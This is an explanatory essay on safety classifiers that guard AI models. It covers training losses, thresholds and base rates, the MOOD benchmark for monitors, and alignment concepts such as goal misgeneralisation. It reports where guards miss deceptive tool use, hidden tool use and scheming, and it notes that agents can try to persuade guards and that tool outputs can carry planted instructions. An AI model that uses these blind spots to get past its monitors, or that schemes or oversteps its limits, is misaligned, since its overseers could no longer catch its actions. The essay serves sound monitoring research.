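# Specification mismatch in safety classifiers: what they are trained to predict and what they are used to do

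## Guard models and how they are trained

A guard model is a separate model or probe that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and can trigger an intervention. Most of the systems that guard models monitor are large language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Determined users still get around that training, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* as their reason for building a second line of defence around Google's Gemini models.

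Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with guard classifiers meant to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older, weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some of the switches were mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model.

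### Where a guard can sit

A guard's position determines how much evidence it has and what it can still prevent. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the main model starts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard of this kind. An input guard can stop a bad request before the main model generates any text, but it sees only the prompt, so it misses a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question. An output guard can check the actual reply, but only after the model has finished writing it.

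Chat services usually show text as the model produces it, so some guards run during generation. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents one version that judges complete texts and a streaming version that scores a response token by token.

A guard can also check how an agent uses its tools. An agent is a model that can take actions, for instance running commands or editing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a guard for the company's programming agent. Before a risky command runs, the guard reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the guard to approve a command. It also removes tool outputs, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions.

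### From a written policy to an intervention

Astroware's guard is a convenient example because the company documented each stage of its development. The first stage is a written policy, which Astroware calls a constitution, after Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It has 29 files describing kinds of harm and 17 describing ordinary harmless use, which together contain 2,940 narrow subcategories. The entry for arson lists words that an arsonist and a fire investigator would both use, such as "accelerant" and "ignition point". It also names the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with arson, such as forensic work and fire-science teaching.

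Language models then write prompts to fit the policy. Each harmful subcategory gets harmless counterparts on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different purpose. Without them, a guard could do well in training by treating "accelerant" as proof of harm. The finished corpus contains 1,259,451 prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are plainly harmless. Each prompt gets its label from the instruction that produced it, with automatic checks afterwards. For much of its data, the Qwen Team instead collected text first and then had several language models vote on the label, using a small set of human judgements as a reference. With either method, the label "harmful" means harmful under the policy used, as the labelling procedure applied it.

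Training adjusts the guard's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. For a new prompt, the trained guard produces a score, here the probability it assigns to a label. The developers compare that score with a threshold chosen using data held back from training. Astroware sets a separate threshold for each label, so that prompts in a high-risk category can be flagged at a lower score than prompts in a category with many legitimate questions.

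A score above the threshold, called a flag, has no effect until someone attaches an action to it. Astroware leaves the choice of action to the application, which may block the prompt, log it, ask the user to clarify, or pass it to a larger model or a human reviewer. In Claude Code, a blocked command returns to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

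A change to the policy changes the training data and, through it, the classifier. After complaints about Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in testing. Anthropic also deliberately kept a safety margin, so the classifier blocks requests that are very likely benign. A flag from this classifier therefore doesn't mean the request was judged harmful.

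### Three forms of guard

*Opir* (2026), a paper on smaller alternatives, notes that most current guards are themselves language models. This form became standard with Meta's Llama Guard. The developer gives the model a text to judge, often along with the policy, and the model writes "safe" or "unsafe", usually with a category. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the label it writes. Such a guard has a general command of language, but running a second language model on every message is expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this could double the cost if the guard is about as capable as the model it protects.

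A classification head is a small extra layer that converts a model's internal representation of a text into one number per category, so the model does not have to write out its verdict. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has a head that does this at every token. Heads also suit encoders, which are small models that read text but do not write it; *Opir* mentions one safety classifier with only 300 million parameters. The list of categories is usually fixed, however. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes older moderation services such as Google's Perspective API for this, because they struggle when a new kind of harm appears.

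A probe is even smaller. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A probe runs a very small classifier on the guarded model's own activations, so most of the computation has already been done. The simplest design multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the whole text, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1.

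A probe that averages over a whole prompt can miss a harmful request surrounded by other text. When Kramár and colleagues hid cyberattack requests in prompts padded with whole code repositories, the averaging probe missed 99% of them. A probe that averages within ten-token windows and uses the highest average missed 3%. Neither probe was trained on long prompts.

Operators often combine different forms of classifier. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones, about 8% of prompts, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars are wide. According to SC Media, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards work similarly, with a probe that screens the traffic and a second classifier that makes the final decision on whatever the probe flags.

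### What the loss teaches

For a guard that chooses between two labels, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy. Write y = 1 if the label is "harmful" and y = 0 if it is "harmless", and let p be the guard's score. The loss on one example is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms applies to each example. If the label is "harmful", the loss is −log p, which is about 0.01 when the guard gives a score of 0.99 and about 4.6 when it gives 0.01. The loss is far higher for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones.

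This penalty pushes the score towards a probability. Suppose 100 training prompts, 30 labelled "harmful" and 70 labelled "harmless", are so alike that the guard cannot tell them apart and must give them all the same score. A score of 0.1 produces an average loss of 0.76, because the 30 harmful prompts each incur a large loss. A score of 0.5 produces 0.69, and a score of 0.3 produces 0.61, the lowest possible. In general, if a share q of indistinguishable prompts is labelled harmful, a score of p produces an average loss of −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]. The slope of this loss is zero where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only at p = q. The guard therefore minimises its loss by giving each input a score equal to the share of inputs like it that are labelled harmful.

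Guard models that generate their verdict as text minimise the same kind of loss, summed over the tokens of the label. The argument also applies to any number of labels.

The result is an ideal that a real guard approaches if it has enough data and is flexible enough to fit them. It also holds only for the mixture of examples used in training. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made its model more permissive, so it labeled some borderline texts "safe" that it had previously labeled "unsafe". By the same logic, if a guard is trained on a corpus in which 35% of prompts are harmful, its scores, read as probabilities, will tend to be too high for traffic in which harmful prompts are rare.

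### Measuring a guard

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 125.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a guard screens 100 harmful prompts and 900 harmless ones, and flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 45 of the harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Some developers instead report the false negative rate, the share of harmful items that the guard misses, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. It is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it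 does not count the 855 harmless prompts that the guard left unflagged.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of harmful items in the traffic, but published figures often omit the base rate. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for the Claude Code guard on 10,000 real commands, and a recall of 83% on a separate sample of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Nobody can calculate what share of blocked commands deserved blocking from these figures without knowing how often the agent oversteps.

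Recall depends on which harmful items a test includes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the guard blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while paid human testers blocked 143 of the same commands. Those commands were designed to be clearly dangerous. The 52 earlier cases came from real sessions, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

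Error rates also change under distribution shift, when the data in use differs from the training data. The smaller HaloGuard model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven standard benchmarks. On a separate multilingual test, it flagged 68.5% of the harmless prompts in Indic languages.

The labels behind all these figures may also be in dispute. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent errors and attributed 51.5% of them to the benchmark, which had labeled requests such as "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. With those labels corrected, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. But Astroware judged the labels by its own policy, so some of the "mislabels" may reflect differences between that policy and the benchmark's definition of harm.

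Unlike the measures so far, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

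Only the order matters here: divide every score by ten and the AUROC stays at 0.83. What the division ruins is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a calibrated guard, about 30% of the prompts that score 0.3 turn out to be harmful. Calibration alone is not worth much either. A guard that gave every prompt in the table a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated and could not tell any two prompts apart. (Developers also speak of "calibrating" a threshold, as Astroware does, when they just mean choosing one.)

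### Training target and deployment function

A classifier's labels, inputs and loss together determine its training target, the quantity it learns to predict. For HaloGuard, this is roughly the probability that a prompt is harmful under Astroware's policy, given the prompt's text. The deployment function is the decision that the operator wants the classifier to serve, including the information, timing and consequences involved. For example, a bank's help desk might need to decide whether to pass a particular prompt to its assistant, which can look up accounts. A specification mismatch is a difference between target and function that remains even if the classifier predicts its target perfectly. Recall, precision, AUROC and similar measures compare scores with labels, so if the test labels follow the same definition as the training labels, all of these measures can be perfect while the mismatch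 remains.

Suppose a weather app predicts each morning whether it will rain at any time before midnight, and is never wrong. One household wants to leave its washing on the line until midnight, so it can follow the forecast. The neighbour needs only two dry hours, from nine to eleven in the morning. If rain starts at ten in the evening, the app will have correctly predicted rain, but the neighbour will have dried the washing indoors unnecessarily. More weather data would not help, because the app made no mistake. The neighbour needs a forecast of whether it will rain between nine and eleven. A forecast of no rain is still useful to both households, because a day without rain is also dry during those two hours.

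## How an accurate classifier can fail at its job

One can reasonably argue that a gap between what a classifier is trained to predict and what it is used to do does no harm. The model estimates probabilities, and a separate rule turns each probability into an action. When the job changes, the operator changes the rule, so whoever trains the model never has to consider the job. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommended this separation for decisions in which one kind of mistake is worse than another. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer.

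### Predict first, decide afterwards

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless item (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because a flag is a mistake only if the item is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

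(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold:

flag when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, start with a more general version where correct decisions can also have costs. They show that those costs can be set to zero without loss of generality, because the choice depends only on how much worse the wrong action is than the right one.

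Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The guard should then flag any prompt whose probability of being harmful is above a threshold of 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. For 100 prompts exactly at the threshold, flagging them all produces about 99 false alarms, and flagging none produces about one miss, which is equally bad. Nearly every prompt the guard flags just above the threshold will be harmless. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to security alerts and adds a rule that escalates very uncertain alerts even when they score slightly below the threshold.

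*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) supports this approach with a proof that predicting first and optimising afterwards is optimal whenever the objective is linear in the predicted quantity. The decision whether to flag an item meets that condition. If y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, the loss from leaving the item alone is C_FN × y and the loss from flagging it is C_FP × (1 − y). Both are linear in y, so the decision requires no information about y beyond its expected value, p.

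*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010) considers classifiers that minimise cross-entropy. It proves that if some setting of the model's weights reproduces the true probabilities, then with enough data, shifting the threshold gives the lowest possible expected cost for any ratio of costs, so the model doesn't need retraining when the costs change. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub and Lam, 2023) shows that when the model class includes the true distribution, fitting the model first and then optimising the decision eventually does better than training the model on the decision itself.

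### What the argument needs

These results rest on five conditions:

- The label is the event that matters to the operator.
- The inputs are the ones available when the operator must decide.
- The training data, including the base rate, match the traffic.
- The costs capture everything that a flag does.
- The loss does not spend a limited model's capacity on distinctions that the decision ignores.

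First, the label may not match what the owner wants to prevent. Suppose a locksmiths' forum uses a classifier that predicts, without error, whether a post explains how to open a lock without its key. The owner wants to avoid helping burglars, and one such post in 500 does help one. The classifier gives every such post a score of 1 and flags it. But the chance that the post helps a burglar is only 0.002, and under the trade-off used above, the owner should flag a post only if that chance is at least 0.01. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because these posts all have the same score, so any threshold flags all of them or none.

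A classifier can also fail when it has less information in use than it had in training. For example, a bank might train a fraud classifier on closed case files, which record whether the customer later disputed the payment. The classifier learns to depend on that entry because it is such strong evidence of fraud, but the entry doesn't exist yet when a shopper is paying. The formula requires the probability of fraud given what the bank knows at that moment, and a classifier trained on complete files may not estimate this accurately without the entry. A guard trained on whole responses or finished agent runs has a similar problem when it must judge an opening paragraph or a single proposed command.

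### Rare harm and many false alarms

A difference in base rate is the easiest failure to repair. Elkan proved a formula for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into the probability that is correct at another. It is simplest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p). With b as the base rate in training and b′ as the base rate in use,

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

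Suppose half the training prompts were harmful, and the guard gives a new prompt a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. In traffic where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the odds become 99 to 9,999, and the probability is about 0.0098. This is just under the threshold of 0.01, so the guard should let the prompt through. An operator who skips this correction will flag it, along with many others. Ling and Sheng show that base rates and costs are interchangeable in this calculation, so using the raw score has the same effect as multiplying the cost of a miss by 9,999.

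Elkan's formula allows the proportion of harmful prompts to differ between training and use, but it assumes that the harmful prompts in use resemble those in training, and that the harmless ones do too.

The base rate also determines how developers should read their test results. On a million prompts from a balanced test set, a guard with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5% would correctly flag about 475,000 harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 2,500 harmless ones. On a million prompts from traffic in which one in 10,000 is harmful, the same guard would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

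| | Balanced test set | One harmful in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 500,000 | 100 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 475,000 | 95 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 2,500 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | 99.5% | about 1.9% |

The guard is equally good at telling the two kinds of prompt apart in both columns. The second column has so many harmless prompts that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false flags than the 95 correct ones. For half its flags to be correct at the same recall, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,500. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false alarm rate likewise limits the performance of systems that watch for computer break-ins.

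*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures how poorly a detector's precision on one dataset can predict its precision on another. One detector had a precision of 100% and 91% on two datasets where the event it looked for was common, but 18.3% on a third, where the event made up 10.5% of items. Using the average of the first two figures as an estimate for the third dataset would have overstated the detector's precision there by 422%. A calculation from the detector's error rates and the new base rate gave 17.7%.

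Precision also depends on the kind of harmless items a classifier sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an apparently respectable AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of runs, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were difficult cases. A developer who knows the base rate but not the mix of harmless traffic could therefore misjudge precision by a factor of three.

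A precision of 1.9% does not necessarily mean the guard is failing. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 99, the 100 harmful prompts in the table produce a loss of 9,900 without the guard. With the guard, the five misses contribute 495 and the false alarms 5,000, for a total of 5,495. The guard is therefore worth having, and a higher threshold might improve it.

But that sum charges the same price for the first false alarm of the day and the five-thousandth. If the flags go to human reviewers, this is unrealistic. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a guard that either allows an agent's action or passes it to a person whose reliability falls as cases accumulate. Suppose reviewers recognise a harmful item only a share r of the time. A flag on a harmful item then saves r × C_FN instead of C_FN, and the threshold becomes

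C_FP / (C_FP + r × C_FN)

If fresh reviewers catch everything, the threshold for sending an item to review is 0.01. If tired reviewers catch only half, it rises to about 0.02. But a higher threshold also sends reviewers fewer cases, which makes them less tired and changes the share they catch. The operator therefore has to find a threshold that suits the workload it creates, and even a perfect probability for each item is not enough to find it.

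Even fixed costs are easy to misstate. Elkan examined a well-known loan dataset whose cost table assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the customer is, so the two entries should be equal. The table counted the missed profit from a good customer as a loss but did not measure the other entries from the same baseline. Costs are even harder to determine in a hospital, because the treatment that follows an alarm changes the outcome that the alarm predicts.

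### Training on the decision

A guard with a threshold of 0.01 should flag a prompt whether its chance of being harmful is 30% or 60%. Cross-entropy still penalises a model for confusing the two. A model with plenty of capacity can learn both this distinction and the one between 0.5% and 2%, which determines whether the guard flags a prompt. A small model may have to give up some accuracy near the threshold to gain accuracy elsewhere.

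*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which a less accurate model leads to better decisions. A driver chooses between two roads. One always costs 1 to drive, and the cost of the other varies with a condition x, such as the weather. A least-squares fit to past trips predicts the variable cost well overall, but it implies that drivers should switch roads at x = 4, when they should switch at about x = 1. A second fit predicts costs less accurately but puts the switch in the right place, so drivers who use it make nearly the best choices available. Predicting costs more accurately for trips with x above 4 doesn't improve anyone's route, because the better road is already obvious there.

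Dmochowski and colleagues give an example closer to a guard. Their two classes form overlapping clouds of points, one stretched horizontally and the other vertically. The ideal boundary between them is curved, but the classifier can only draw a straight line. As misses are given more weight relative to false alarms, the best line rotates, and the best lines at the two extremes are at right angles to each other. Changing the threshold shifts the line sideways without rotating it. So for most weightings, no threshold turns the ordinary cross-entropy solution into the best straight line. The simplest probes on a language model's activations also draw a flat boundary, so they may have this limitation. It is probably less of a concern for a guard that is a large language model.

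Decision-focused learning trains a model on the quality of the decisions it leads to. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposed a loss that measures how much worse a decision based on the prediction is than the best possible decision. For a guard, the loss is C_FN for a miss, C_FP for a false alarm and zero for a correct decision, regardless of how far the score is from the threshold.

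This loss is awkward to train on. A slight change in a score usually leaves the decision as it was, so the loss doesn't change and the training algorithm gets no hint about which way to adjust the weights. At the threshold the loss jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother substitute. For classifiers, Dmochowski and colleagues favour a simpler one, which multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by the cost of getting that example wrong:

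L = −[C_FN × y log p + C_FP × (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Training now includes the penalties for each type of error, and the guard flags at a score of 0.5. Changing the ratio of those penalties requires retraining, which the two-stage method avoids.

The benefit of training a model on the decision, rather than predicting first and then deciding, depends on how wrong the model is. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compared how likely each method was to produce a very bad decision. Training on the decision did better when the model fit the world poorly, but predicting first could do better when the model was nearly right. Liu's explanation for the second result is that turning predictions into decisions discards much of the information in the data, so a model that could have used that information learns more slowly.

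Decision-focused models can also do badly when their task changes. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) trained models to find the shortest paths across a grid, then swapped the start and the destination. Existing decision-focused methods got much worse, while squared-error training held up best. In a knapsack test, however, squared-error training suffered more when the knapsack was smaller than in training. The path result is still a reason to be cautious about decision-focused training if a guard's job is expected to change.

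Decision-focused training would not help the locksmiths' forum. It compares decisions with the same labels, so it would count every flag on a lock-opening post as correct. It can improve the use of limited capacity and account for consequences that someone has specified, but it can't detect that the labels describe the wrong event.

### Noise, calibration and shift

Several other faults can produce the same symptoms as a specification mismatch. A mismatch differs in that its symptoms would remain even if the classifier predicted its training target perfectly. Perfect prediction would solve the problem of limited capacity, but it would not help the forum owner, the bank at the till or the tired reviewers.

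Label noise comes from annotators misapplying a definition that may itself be right. Even a little noise can do a lot of damage at low thresholds. If annotators mark 1% of harmless prompts as harmful at random, the score that minimises the loss is at least 0.01 even for a plainly harmless prompt, so a guard with a threshold of 0.01 flags everything. A developer who knows the error rate can correct the scores, and a second round of labelling will remove many of the errors. Disagreement is harder to remove. Competent people differ about what needs approval, so *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats the label on an agent's action as a spread of opinions among reviewers.

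Guards that classify well can still be poorly calibrated, which is a separate fault. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but give less reliable confidence estimates. Qwen3Guard is also wrong with more than 90% confidence substantially more often than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model. This is a serious problem for an operator who applies the cost formula directly. Ling and Sheng describe a simple alternative, which is to try different thresholds on held-back data and keep the one with the lowest cost. This method only needs the guard's scores to rank cases well, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

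Under distribution shift, the label still means the same thing and the operator still wants the same decision, but the items themselves have changed.

### The MOOD benchmark

It is hard to measure how distribution shift affects guard models, because developers have trained the existing ones on huge collections of known failures, and testers can't easily find a kind of failure the guards haven't seen in training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guards on deliberately narrow data. Their benchmark is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

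The guard's training set has 85,164 conversations, built from prompts in a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. One language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second judged how harmful each one was. The researchers kept seven kinds of failure out of this set and used them for testing. Some tests use unusual prompts, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) or conversations about code. In others, the assistant gives a strange reply to an ordinary prompt, such as flattering the user extremely or trying to control them. The researchers also used a language model to check that the seven failures were nearly absent from the training data.

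Each threshold was set so that the guard flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations, and recall was then measured at that threshold. These results are for guards built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The last column adds two detectors of unfamiliar text.

| Kind of unsafe conversation | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
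| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

One guard catches nine in ten familiar failures but misses almost all of the deceptive tool use and every example of insecure code. Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the guard alone. Excluding the familiar conversations lowers the average to 31.3% over the seven unfamiliar kinds.

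The first detector measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model trained on safe conversations. The second measures Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the guard's internal activations on a new conversation are from its activations on safe training conversations, adjusted for how the safe activations are spread. The researchers added the detectors' combined score to the guard's score. They gave the combined score the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar failures, so that no unfamiliar data influenced the choice.

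With both detectors, the reported average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, and the average over the seven unfamiliar kinds rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of the gain came from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. Perplexity works well on flattery because flattering words appear throughout the reply. But a false statement about one failed tool call affects only a few words, and the signal disappears when the detector averages over the whole conversation.

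The improvement is modest, but getting it from a larger guard would have taken much more compute. In a second family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or outperformed a single guard about 20 times larger. Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data helped, by training guards on six of the unfamiliar failures and testing them on the seventh. To allow for overlap between the failures, they compared each result with what guards trained on just one extra failure each had caught collectively. Variety made a large difference for hidden tool use and scheming, but little for most of the rest.

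The detectors can also produce false positives. When the team translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 safe Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering recall on unsafe conversations. The detector had worked as designed, since it detects unfamiliar inputs and Swahili was new to it. But it is used to help catch harm, so this remedy for distribution shift introduced a small specification mismatch. Developers can correct it by adding safe examples of each new kind of harmless input to the training data, provided that someone reviews the flags.

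### Outer alignment, misgeneralisation and the labeller's answer

Researchers who study whether AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals similarly distinguish a wrong target from a right target that was badly learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the first problem outer alignment, which means closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers want. Inner alignment concerns a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the training objective. The paper notes that image classifiers do not generally carry out such a search. The same is presumably true of most guards, so outer alignment is the more useful comparison here.

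In a later post, *clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger defined an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is aligned with human intentions. Specification mismatch is likewise defined by the failures that remain when a classifier predicts its target perfectly. However, an autonomous agent's objective shapes everything the agent does, whereas an operator's rule determines what action follows from a guard's score, so a good rule can sometimes make up for a poor target.

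Alex Turner objects to the alignment version of this distinction. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of his essay, reports that he criticises the plan of writing everything people want into a loss and then producing a model that cares only about that loss. He argues that each step contains a needless difficulty or assumption. Safety classifiers give his objection some support. The case for predicting first and deciding afterwards shows that a loss can be useful without expressing the operator's whole purpose.

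In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal even though its training target is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, collecting the coin coincides with reaching the end of the level. The agent learns to go to the end, and continues to do so when the coin is somewhere else.

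Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a model can learn an unintended rule from examples, without any reward. They gave a language model ten examples of simple sums, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they asked for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first" fitted the examples. More generally, the paper describes two versions of a model that do equally well on the training data but differ on new data. Which version results depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance. The same applies to classifiers. In MOOD's training data, function calls always succeed and are labelled "safe". A guard that treats all function calls as safe fits that data as well as one that checks whether the assistant reported the result honestly.

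Shah and colleagues fixed one of their agents by making its training more varied. The agent had learned to hoard shields because monsters were nearly always present in its short training games, and training on longer games with quiet periods corrected this. The uneven results on MOOD suggest that guards will not always be so easy to fix.

The problem is harder when the labeller can be wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. The designers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple scenes in which people can be sure of the answer. Later, the system may find a plan in which the diamond is stolen but the camera feed looks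 normal.

Two very different reporters would do well in training. The direct translator uses the predictor's internal model of events to report where the diamond is. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. On scenes that people understand, the two give identical answers and so have the same loss, which means the training data provide no reason to expect one over the other. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

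Averaging can remove random labelling errors, but errors that every labeller would make become part of the training target. A guard trained on another model's verdicts, as in MOOD, predicts its target perfectly if it always agrees with that model, even on text the model labels wrongly.

Attempts to favour the honest reporter have run into difficulties. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories consistent with the video, then answer from that story. Its answers would vary with the internal state but be no more truthful. If the same labellers also marked the test set, a guard that had learned their mistakes would score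 better on it than one that had learned the truth.

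## Content filters: one labelling policy, many deployers' rules

A content filter's training labels follow one organisation's rules, but the organisation that installs it may have different rules. A site for horror fiction permits scenes that a homework helper for ten-year-olds should block. A filter could predict the homework helper's labels perfectly and still wrongly block much of what horror writers post. This mismatch can occur even when the filter receives the whole prompt or post, is used on the same kind of material it was trained on, and gives one verdict on each item.

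### Llama Guard's replaceable list

Meta's Llama Guard was an early attempt to make one filter serve many sets of rules. Its prompt contains a list of hazard categories, followed by the conversation to classify. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents the list as a template slot that developers can fill with other categories.

*Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, acknowledged that a deployer's guidelines might differ from the ones used in training, and proposed two ways to adapt the model. In zero-shot prompting, the deployer puts its own category names in the prompt, with or without descriptions. Few-shot prompting adds two to four examples for each category, including safe examples that closely resemble unsafe ones. Neither method changes the model's weights.

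Meta's experts still labelled the training data using Meta's list. *DynaGuard* (2025), which presents a later guard for user-written policies, describes Llama Guard's zero-shot adaptation as limited outside topics related to toxicity. Meta's list also changed between versions. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) counts six categories in the first version and 13 in the third, which uses a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons.

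### Qwen3Guard's third label

The Qwen Team gave disputed content its own label in Qwen3Guard. The model labels a text "safe" or "unsafe" if that verdict would hold in most settings, and "controversial" if the verdict depends on context or could reasonably differ between applications.

Annotators had produced few examples of the third label, "controversial", so the team used models to label more. It split the training data into two halves and trained two models on the first half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked any text on which they disagreed as "controversial". The team repeated the procedure with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to clean up labelling errors.

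An operator still has to decide whether to treat a controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reprints the published results for the 4-billion-parameter streaming version, which also checks prompts, as F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Prompt benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 73.0 | 81.7 |
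| OpenAI Moderation | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| Aegis | 85.9 | 75.5 |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 85.9 |

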